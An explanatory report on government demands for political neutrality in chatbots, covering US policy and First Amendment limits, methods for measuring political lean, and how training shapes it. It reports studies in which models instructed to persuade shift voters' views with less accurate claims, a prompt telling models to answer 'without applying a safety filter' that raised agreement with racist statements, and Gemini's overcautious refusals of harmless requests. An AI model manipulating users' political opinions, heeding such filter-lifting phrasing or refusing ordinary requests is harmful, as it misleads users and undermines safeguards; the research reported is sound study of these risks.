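# Government demands for political neutrality in language models: legal limits and practical effects

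## What are governments asking of language models?

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to users' requests, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

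The order covers only models the government buys, and in it Trump wrote that Washington should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. Regulators and politicians of both US parties have gone further by pressing companies over what chatbots tell the public, and China and India have issued rules on the subject. All of them want some say in how a private company's product handles political questions. In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits such demands. They are also technically difficult to meet in any country, because no language model has a single setting for politics.

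### Where politics enters a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and at each stage somebody makes choices that affect how it handles politics, often without having politics in mind.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. For each passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times. The political choice at this stage is what goes into the collection. Engineers remove spam and hateful text, which requires defining "hateful", and decide how much weight to give newspapers against forums, or English against other languages. A model fresh from pretraining has no steady political position. It will continue a socialist or a libertarian pamphlet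 if given the first lines.

Post-training turns this text predictor into a chatbot that answers questions consistently. Developers train the model on example conversations written by employees, contractors or another model. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use those marks to train a second program, a reward model, to predict what raters will prefer, and then train the chatbot further towards answers that score well. The chatbot's answers therefore depend on who the raters are, and even more on the company's guidelines for rating. Whoever writes those guidelines has to specify, for example, whether a good answer about abortion should set out both sides, decline to take part, or give a view.

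A company can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model before the user's first message. It might use the prompt to tell the model not to share its opinions, or to distrust certain kinds of sources. This is the easiest way to respond to an official's complaint, because an employee can rewrite the prompt in minutes and change the chatbot's answers for every user without retraining the model.

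Last, many companies run output filters, which are separate programs that check the request or the drafted answer and can block or replace it. The company chooses which subjects to filter. For example, it might block questions about candidates during an election and send users to a search engine instead. The filter doesn't change the model, so the same model can answer freely on one service and refuse on another.

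An official who demands a "neutral" model leaves much unspecified. The company can respond by retraining the model, or by adding a line to the system prompt without changing the model itself.

### Four means of pressure

A government can attach conditions to its purchases, enforce laws that apply to every business, make informal threats, or simply command the result. Each has a recent example:

- August 2023, direct command: China put into force rules under which public generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values".
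- July 2025, informal threat: Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta demanding that they explain chatbot answers that ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.
- July 2026, enforcement of a general law: the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement about chatbots and political bias, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).
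- October 2026, condition on purchases: the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

These demands differ mostly in what happens to a company that refuses. A company that dislikes a purchase condition can give up the contract. It cannot opt out of consumer law, and its only way to avoid a direct command may be to leave the country's market. An official can easily make an informal threat, and no judge reviews it unless the company sues. In practice the categories overlap. For example, Bailey demanded explanations in his letters, but he also had the power to bring a case.

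Purchase conditions can also affect the models the public uses, because a developer that sells the same model to the government and the public may find it cheaper to change it once for everyone. The Axios article *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* described the White House budget office's guidance on carrying out Trump's order as one attempt to make AI companies "fall in line" after years of Republican complaints about liberal bias online.

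### Why officials care

One incident did much to make the subject political. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and pictures of America's Founding Fathers included non-white people, as MobileSyrup reported in *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that because the company has users all over the world, it had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, a picture of football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is plainly wrong. Over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests outright. Google stopped Gemini from generating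 images of people while it worked on a fix.

Seventeen months later, Trump cited the case in his executive order without naming Google. He wrote that a major model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developers put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Raghavan and Trump both trace the pictures to something Google did on purpose during tuning, but they disagree about whether the result reflected an ideology or a default that nobody had tested properly. The incident is fairly weak evidence about how Gemini answers political questions in text, because a separate image model, Imagen 2, generated the pictures.

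The larger worry is influence over voters, though most Americans do not yet use chatbots for politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections*, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, while 24% used them to check something they had seen or heard. Still, a fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people, and a handful of companies supply most of the answers they get.

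A chatbot instructed to change people's political opinions can do so, and by more than a typical campaign advertisement does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, the first with 12,988 people recruited online in August 2025. On one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch an unrelated video, watch a human advocate argue in favour for 30 to 60 seconds, or chat with a model instructed to argue in favour. The typical chat ran to seven turns, with about 600 words from the model and 70 from the person. Compared with the unrelated video, the human advocate raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the other issue, chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage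 moved 13.6% of people, compared with an estimated effect of 5.9 points for an advertisement from an earlier study, after adjustment for differences between the two samples.

The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, since a conversation takes longer than a one-minute video. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions straight afterwards, when any effect should be near its largest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the effect lasts in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. The leading models moved the average rating by about 9 to 12 points relative to a control group. This is average movement along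 a scale, so it does not compare directly with the American figures, which count people who changed sides. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also studied what makes a model persuasive. Two releases of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, whereas their fitted curve predicts a gain of only about 1.6 points from ten times as much computing power in training. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Persuasiveness thus depends heavily on decisions that a company makes late in development and can revise, and officials can press the company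 to change them.

Persuasion can also lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found in two studies that conversations with a persuasive model increased the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, on topics such as nuclear disarmament.

Trump's order, however, is mainly about chatbots that lean a little while answering ordinary questions, rather than chatbots instructed to persuade. The closest test of that kind of lean is an older and smaller study, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, each person played a city mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then discussed the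 plan with the chatbot and revised it. Democrats who had the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal version raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6.

People's opinions shifted even towards the other party's side, but the researchers had deliberately made the slant strong. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version took no position on 76% of the items, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal version. A product with a mild slant would presumably shift opinions less, but the experiment cannot show how much less. In a second task, on obscure policy topics, the liberal version did not raise support for liberal causes any more than the neutral version did, because the neutral version also moved members of both parties in that direction.

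It is less clear whether knowing about the slant protects people. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who noticed the bias moved as much as those who did not, though the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* randomly assigned some of its 2,144 American participants, in December 2025 and January 2026, to read, before the conversation, a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The model then persuaded them less. An explicit warning in advance may protect people better than a vague suspicion formed during the chat. If so, there is some reason to prefer rules that require companies to disclose a slant over rules that forbid one, although a false warning would make an honest chatbot less persuasive just as effectively.

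### The First Amendment in brief

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to the states, but neither restricts private companies. OpenAI may therefore give ChatGPT any political lean it likes, and a user who objects has no First Amendment claim against the company. If an official orders OpenAI to change the lean, the company may well have a claim against the official, but only if the chatbot's answers count as somebody's speech, whether the company's or the user's.

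Courts first look at whether a law applies to speech because of its subject or message. If it does, the law is content-based. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a town's rules that set different size limits for political, ideological and directional signs, although the town had no evident wish to silence anyone. Viewpoint discrimination is the more serious form, in which the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion expressed. A ban on chatbots discussing abortion would be content-based, while a ban on chatbots defending abortion rights would also discriminate by viewpoint.

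Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a private speaker to make or carry. In the classic case, *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The doctrine matters for neutrality because a duty to be balanced can force a company to include arguments it would rather leave out.

How strictly a court then reviews the rule depends on its type. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which generally means that no less restrictive measure would work. Intermediate scrutiny applies to rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message, such as the volume limits for concerts in New York's Central Park that the Supreme Court upheld in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989).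 Under this test, the government needs to show only that the rule serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

A law requiring every chatbot to be even-handed about politics would bind left and right alike, much as a volume limit would. But it would apply only to political subjects, and an official would have to read the answers to decide whether the company had obeyed. Both features make strict scrutiny more likely. Purchases and informal pressure are harder to classify. A government has more freedom to choose what it wants when it buys a product than when it regulates one. When an official privately presses a company, the first dispute is usually over whether the official threatened it or only tried to persuade it.

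## How is a model's political lean measured, and what has been found?

Enforcing a political neutrality rule requires measuring how far a model departs from neutrality. Researchers give the model a task and compare its answers with the scoring key of a questionnaire, an opinion poll, the votes of real parties, newspaper coverage, readers' judgments, or the model's own answer to the opposite request. The measured lean depends on the test, so the same model can lean left on one test and show no lean on another.

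### Political questionnaires

Most researchers have used quizzes written for people, especially the Political Compass Test, a public website that dates from 2001. Respondents rate 62 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The site turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

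Chatbots usually score in the left-libertarian quarter. In one early variant, Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while playing a party supporter. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ordinary answers correlated at 0.957 with its answers as a Democrat and at −0.118 with its answers as a conservative. The comparison relies on how ChatGPT portrays a Democrat, which may be a caricature.

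In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues describe a more basic problem. Researchers normally force the model to choose one of the four answers, which ordinary users rarely do. When Röttger's team dropped that requirement, models gave different answers. The answers also changed when the team reworded the requirement or slightly paraphrased the statements.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how large such effects are. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each condition they drew 300 combinations of settings, varying the language (14 in all), the preamble, the wording and order of the instructions, the labels on the answers and the order of the options. They calculated the expected score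 from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answers, so that the result would not depend on chance in a single reply.

The website keeps its scoring key private, so the team submitted 372 random answer sheets and reconstructed the key from the results. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. A model that always picks the first option, which is "strongly disagree" on the usual form, scores about 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale. A researcher would mistake it for an authoritarian model, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

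Reversing the options and labels and averaging the results removes this error but creates another, because a model whose answers don't depend on the statements scores in the exact centre and looks moderate. This happened with the smallest Gemma model, which gave half its answers to the left and half to the right, as it would if it answered at random.

Among models that did respond to the statements, the settings moved the scores by amounts that matter:

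- Changing the language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. There was no simple split between widely spoken languages and smaller ones such as Slovenian.
- In chat, telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" went with a shift of 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end. Average agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale.
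- Letting models write a free answer before choosing an option put them 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points further towards the libertarian end than plain multiple choice. With only 12 matching set-ups per model, chance could explain those gaps. They grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points when the model also reasoned at length first.

For comparison, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an average economic score of −2.73. A shift of 0.8 points would not move it across the centre line, but it could easily change a ranking of several models or move a model near the centre to the other side. A headline that places a chatbot at an exact point on the compass after one run of the test therefore deserves little trust.

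The general direction of the results is more reliable. Averaged over all settings, the share of left-leaning economic answers rose with model size, from 50% to 71% in the Gemma family and from 55% to 67% in the Qwen family. Debevc and colleagues did not test the much larger commercial models that most people use, though earlier questionnaire studies of ChatGPT also found a left lean.

They also asked the models to answer as centrists, which is close to what an official might want a company to put in a system prompt. This changed how strongly the largest Gemma model answered more than which side it took. On economic statements, its share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. On social statements, its share of libertarian answers stayed at about 70%.

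Even a perfectly stable score would not measure how far a model is from the average voter, in the United States or anywhere else. The site's creators fixed the centre of the compass in 2001, and it is not tied to current public opinion.

### Opinion polls

Polls let researchers measure a model's lean against the opinions of real people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers with the percentages of each demographic group that chose them. For example, if 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and the model assigns a 75% probability to "support", its response is close to that of Democrats. Averaging over many questions shows which groups the model resembles.

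"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" found a gap between models' answers and the US public's opinions about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models tuned with human ratings leaned left, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not close the gap. These results are now mainly of historical interest because companies have long since replaced the models.

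The method also has the weakness that Röttger's team identified, because it relies on forced multiple choice. It measures how well a model represents the public rather than whether its answers are fair or correct, so a model with a perfect score would repeat the public's mistakes.

### Parliamentary votes

A questionnaire's author chooses which issues to include, and that choice can tilt the result. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoided this by using motions that parliaments had voted on: 2,701 in the Netherlands, 10,584 in Norway and 2,480 in Spain. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against what remained. Then they counted how often each model voted with each party.

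In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with far-right parties such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Paraphrasing the instruction flipped some votes, mostly in the smaller models, but did not change the overall pattern.

Agreement rates can mislead, however. A model that voted for nearly everything would agree most with whichever parties voted for the most motions, whatever their ideology. The researchers also analysed the same votes by working out how parties' votes relate to their positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which are assigned by political scientists, and using that relationship to place the models. This gives a milder picture. In the Netherlands, the models came out at the centre-left on economics. On social questions they scored about 5 to 6, far from the progressive parties, which score 1 to 2, and closer to the Christian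 Democrats.

In a more telling experiment, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues kept the text of each motion fixed and changed only the party named as its proposer. They compared each result with the same model's vote when the prompt named no party. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions without a party name and 50 of the same motions when the prompt attributes them to Vox, its score for Vox is −10%. A general habit of voting yes cannot produce that difference, because it would affect both votes.

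Most models became less supportive when the prompt named a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. But Llama 2 tended to become more supportive whichever party the prompt named, and Mistral's model became less supportive with nearly every Norwegian party. The experiment covers only older or small models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current products.

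### News summaries and readers' ratings

People ask chatbots to summarise the news more often than to vote on a motion. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. They compared each summary with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

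The summaries were about equally similar to left- and right-leaning coverage. Gemini's were closer to right-leaning coverage than GPT's were, by 0.005 on a similarity scale where 1 means a perfect match. This difference is tiny, though statistically significant with so many articles. The measure could also miss bias, because left- and right-leaning reports of the same event share most of their names and facts. A summary could leave out a fact that embarrasses one side and still get almost the same score.

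Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how little a label like "right-leaning" carries over from one task to another. They told the four models to vote as delegates on 5,602 United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Gemini leaned furthest right of the four when summarising American news, but its votes least resembled those of the United States, which ranked 181st of 200 delegations by agreement with Gemini.

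Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had users, rather than software, rate the slant of models' answers to political questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall teaches, reports that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers from many models, and more users trusted those answers.

Reader ratings measure how slanted a model's answers seem to the people who read them, which is what officials complain about. They also assess ordinary prose rather than forced-choice answers. But readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, and they can miss slant that comes from leaving something out. A company that trained its model to please these raters might get answers that sound balanced but contain less information.

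### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test gives a model the same request from two opposed political sides and compares the quality of the answers. It needs no outside definition of the centre, because a model passes if it treats both sides equally well. The most fully documented example is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tested two of the company's own models and four from competitors. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in US politics with nine kinds of task for each, such as writing an essay, weighing the evidence or telling a funny story.

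Anthropic published its scoring rules in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. To illustrate the rules with an invented example, suppose a model receives two separate prompts, "Argue that raising the minimum wage helps low-paid workers" and "Argue that raising the minimum wage hurts low-paid workers". It answers the first with three paragraphs, two statistics and an example, and the second with four bullet points and no evidence.

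A grader, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. For arguments, it is instructed to compare evidence and persuasiveness. The scoring program uses only the probability the grader assigns to "similarly helpful", with a cut-off of 50%. If the grader assigns 70% to the first answer being better, 5% to the second and 25% to "similarly helpful", the pair fails. If a fuller second answer raised the last figure to 52%, the pair would pass and count as much as a pair at 99%.

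A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Meta's |

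The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that such prompts can noticeably change the results. The missing prompt may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini came first without one.

The scores also don't show which side a model favours. Llama 4 scored 66%, failing about 460 of the 1,350 pairs, but it would have received the same score whether those failures all favoured liberals or were split evenly between liberals and conservatives. An official who suspects a liberal slant therefore cannot use the scores to check for one.

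The grader also rated each answer separately for refusals and for its treatment of opposing views. Refusals were rare, from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The scale for opposing views runs from 1, a clear and direct argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, with 46% of its answers at the top of that scale, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5. It is debatable whether a high figure is good, since someone who asked for a persuasive essay may not want a heavily hedged one.

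Any two long answers will differ somewhat, and Anthropic's score does not separate this ordinary variation from political bias. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) does so in a test of seven open models on international conflicts. The researchers wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits an act such as a war crime against another, then swapped the two countries' names and kept every other fact the same. Some pairs were in real conflict or tension, like Russia and Ukraine. Others were control pairs, made up of either peaceful neighbours, like France and Germany, or invented countries, about which no model can have learned a prejudice.

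A grader scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. Answers to the control pairs also differed, which gives a baseline for inconsistency unrelated to politics. But all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 points for Gemma 4 and up to 2.11 for one version of Qwen 3.5. For some models, much of the gap arose because they refused the task or disputed the scenario for only one of the two countries. A domestic test could use the same design, with control pairs on subjects that don't divide the parties.

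### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) a month before Anthropic's results. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. Each set of five ranges from an emotionally charged liberal question, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative prompt describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border.

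OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the company's own reference answers scored above zero.

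Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and the effect was stronger for liberal questions than for conservative ones, though The Decoder noted that this gap looked smaller in GPT-5. The gap means that the models went along somewhat more with angry liberal users than with angry conservative ones, which is different from giving left-wing answers to a questionnaire.

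OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be higher. If one response in a hundred were about politics, it could be as high as 1%.

### What self-grading can miss

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own products and chose the topics, the definition of bias and the grader. They also train their models towards the ideals they test for, and OpenAI wrote that it built its prompts for training as well as testing. Once a company trains on a test, a better score may show only that the model has learned the test. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can at least repeat the work with a different grader. Both companies concentrated on American politics. Anthropic scored single replies, so its results would not reveal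 a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

An inaccurate answer can pass as unbiased under either company's definition. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* pointed out that none of the five faults OpenAI checks for concerns accuracy. Anthropic's grader considers accuracy when it compares explanations, but two equally inaccurate answers can still pass as a pair.

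Using a model as the grader adds its own problems. Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 against GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Chance inflates these rates because most pairs are even-handed. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the two models scored 0.55.

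The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one politely said only that the issue is complex and people disagree. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Claude's grading seems better, since a model that argues for one side and offers the other only platitudes is not treating them equally. Still, Llama 4's low score depends partly on which model did the grading.

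Graders that agree may still share a blind spot. If Claude and GPT-5 both learned from similar text to treat one side's vocabulary as the neutral term, both would pass answers that use it. Abboud and colleagues took more precautions. They chose a grader from a company whose models were not in the test, repeated the grading with a model from another developer, hid the country names from both graders on some pairs, and had two people score 50 pairs blind. Their conclusions held up, and an outside body could run the same checks for domestic politics because none of them requires access to a company's secrets.

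Anthropic has continued to test for political bias. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic described the results on bias and integrity as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes a section on political even-handedness. Comparing a model with the same company's previous model can reveal a sudden change, but it doesn't show how the model compares with competitors' models. The scores in the table above are for models from 2025.

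### Where the methods agree

Studies using questionnaires, parliamentary votes and readers' ratings have all found that most models lean somewhat to the left. Since these methods have different weaknesses, a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. The lean is clearest when researchers make a model take a position. It nearly disappears in news summaries, and most leading models give both sides similar help when asked to argue a case. So a model can lean left by default and still do competent work for a conservative user. If a government demanded neutrality without specifying a test, each company could choose a test that its model passes.

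The exceptions are mostly a matter of degree. Gemini is slightly to the right of its competitors in summaries, and the smallest models show no lean because they hardly respond to the questions. The sharpest exception concerns China. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, wording each question three ways and taking the majority answer. DeepSeek's model sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about Chinese policy, including Xinjiang, Tibet and the South China Sea. GPT-5 never did, and Gemini did only on Tibet.

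Some of the questions offered only two sides, which pushed models to pick one, and changing the language of the prompt was the most effective way to change a model's stance. But DeepSeek received the same questions as the other models. Its answers on women's rights, the war in Ukraine and American foreign policy matched those of nearly every other model, so a test limited to issues like these would have missed the difference.

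## How does training create or change a political lean?

When researchers make a chatbot take a position, its answers are usually somewhat left of centre. That lean could come from pretraining, post-training or the system prompt. To distinguish between these sources, researchers change one stage while holding the rest fixed, or compare the same model before and after a stage. Most use small open models, because companies rarely release the training data or unfinished versions of their commercial models.

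### The text a model learns from

Feng, Park and colleagues ran an early controlled test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on six similar-sized collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They filtered out hateful posts, then scored each version on the Political Compass Test. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In one case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from +2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

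Only the added text differed between versions, so the experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a lean. But companies don't train chatbots only on one side's Reddit posts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the actual training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

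Well over 90% of the documents were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. In the main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, 3.8% leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Across the pretraining collections, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.7 to 2.6. The post-training data for OLMo 3 contained less political content, but the ratio was higher, at 6.3 in the example conversations and 4.5 in the preference pairs.

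Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the stances of the models trained on those documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. With only eight issues per model, the uncertainty is large. The plausible range for Falcon 2 is 0.46 to 0.98, and the result for Pythia could be due to chance. Correlation also ignores any constant gap, so a model that was equally far to the left of its data on every issue would still score 1. The result shows that models and their training data tend to be most left-leaning on the same issues, but it doesn't show how much of the models' lean the data caused.

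### Before and after post-training

A base model has only been pretrained, so comparing it with its finished chatbot should show what post-training adds. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, ten times each. The chatbots came out left of centre on all but the Nolan Test, which rated most of them as centrist. Five base models scored close to the centre.

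The base models' results seem to suggest that post-training creates the lean, but a model that picked answers at random would score in the same place. On average, 42% of the base models' answers were unusable, and when Rozado read a sample himself, he agreed with the automatic coding only 56% of the time. He called this part of the study inconclusive. A lean could already exist after pretraining and become visible only once the model can answer questions coherently.

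Later work partly supports this. Rozado's follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again placed base models at the centre using questionnaires, but found a very mild left lean in them using three other methods. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared how favourably models wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The base versions of Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 already favoured Biden, and the post-trained versions favoured him more. On neutral questions, the gap in sentiment grew from 0.127 to 0.184. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and also found post-trained models generally further left, though it described the measurements as often unstable.

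The most careful comparison is in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which put questions from a large US election survey to base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers asked each question ten times, five of them with the answer options reversed, and dropped a fourth model because its base version always picked the first option. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in the 2022 survey, the post-trained versions all scored near −2.75. Compared with its base version, Qwen was 3.4 points further left, Falcon 2.9, and Llama, whose base version was already liberal, 1.0. The 2024 survey gave similar shifts.

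Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. Rozado's doubt still applies to some extent, because the base models Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which poor understanding would also produce. Their result may be compatible with the data study, since Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already took the same sides as the later versions, only more weakly. Pretraining may set the direction of the lean, and post-training its strength. A decisive test would give identical post-training to modern models pretrained on politically different text.

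Post-training also makes models more neutral when the question allows a neutral answer. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with a conservative attack and "Abortion access in America should be" with a liberal appeal. The post-trained model answered both with a neutral overview. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral answers rose after post-training from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

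Tam also trained a simple classifier on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A prompt's position along that direction is its partisan score. The scores of the 84 prompts spanned 1.75 points in the base model and only 0.40 in the post-trained one. The direction was still present after post-training, and strengthening the model's activity along it could still produce partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong party. The comparison is rough because Tam found the direction in the post-trained model and then applied it to the base model. Still, it suggests that post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge of partisan argument without removing that knowledge.

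Tam suggests that the familiar left lean may be a product of forced-choice tests, but these tests probably explain only part of it. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other models judged the answers. They rated most answers neutral, but every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. The judges rated 17.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers liberal and 2.8% conservative. They agreed with one another only modestly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

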